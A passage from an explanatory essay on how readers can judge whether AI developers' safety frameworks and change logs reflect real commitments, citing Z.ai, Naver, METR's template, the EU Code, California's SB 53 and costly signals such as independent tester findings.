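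Z.ai also told the Future of Life Institute that it had trained its model on potentially dangerous tasks, in areas including biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, to see how capable it could become. This demanding test is especially relevant to models that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI and xAI had not done it, though OpenAI argued that it was unnecessary for models whose weights it keeps private. Z.ai's statements are unverified, and the company also claimed to have a published framework, so they justify a closer look more than a higher score.

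A compulsory filing should change a reader's belief about biological or cyber risks only if the company describes tests for them and attaches results.

Naver's case shows why the search should go beyond the policy. The company explained the end of its evaluation rule in a press release. Its 2024 policy is publicly available only as an English summary, so some apparent additions in the new version may not be new. Readers who know the language should allow perhaps another half hour to search the company's news pages and the regulator's website, and other readers should record these checks as unknown.

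### When templates include the signals

METR's pre-frontier template already includes many of these signals as promises, such as the change log, the published scores and the outside audit. A company can copy these promises in minutes, so they separate substantive from ceremonial commitments only after the company has had time to keep or break them.

Laws can weaken a signal in the same way. The EU Code requires signatories to explain how and why they changed their frameworks, and California's SB 53 has a similar rule. Zhu compared revisions made before and after the California law took effect and found that 60% of changes were not clearly mentioned before and 67% after. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law, but the early results are not encouraging. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a promise. A developer could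 still satisfy such a rule with a marked-up copy that buries the important edits among trivial ones.

Language models make the written signals even easier to produce, since they can draft a plausible change log, a tailored policy or a polite reply to an email. Readers will probably have to rely more on track records, as the employers on Freelancer.com did. For an AI developer, that means a series of dated releases, each with results that outsiders can reproduce. Such a record takes years to build, which puts honest new companies at a disadvantage.

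A tester's confirmation remains hard to fake as long as the tester has a reputation to lose and publishes some unfavourable findings. A company's admissions also remain hard to fake if they involve a lost sale or a postponed launch, although companies may learn to stage minor admissions.

Some imitation of these signals would do good, because a company that runs biological tests only to impress its customers may still learn that its model is dangerous. But it may choose tests its model is sure to pass. Readers can make this harder by varying what they ask for, such as a particular model's results on a date they choose, or the last test result that changed a release.
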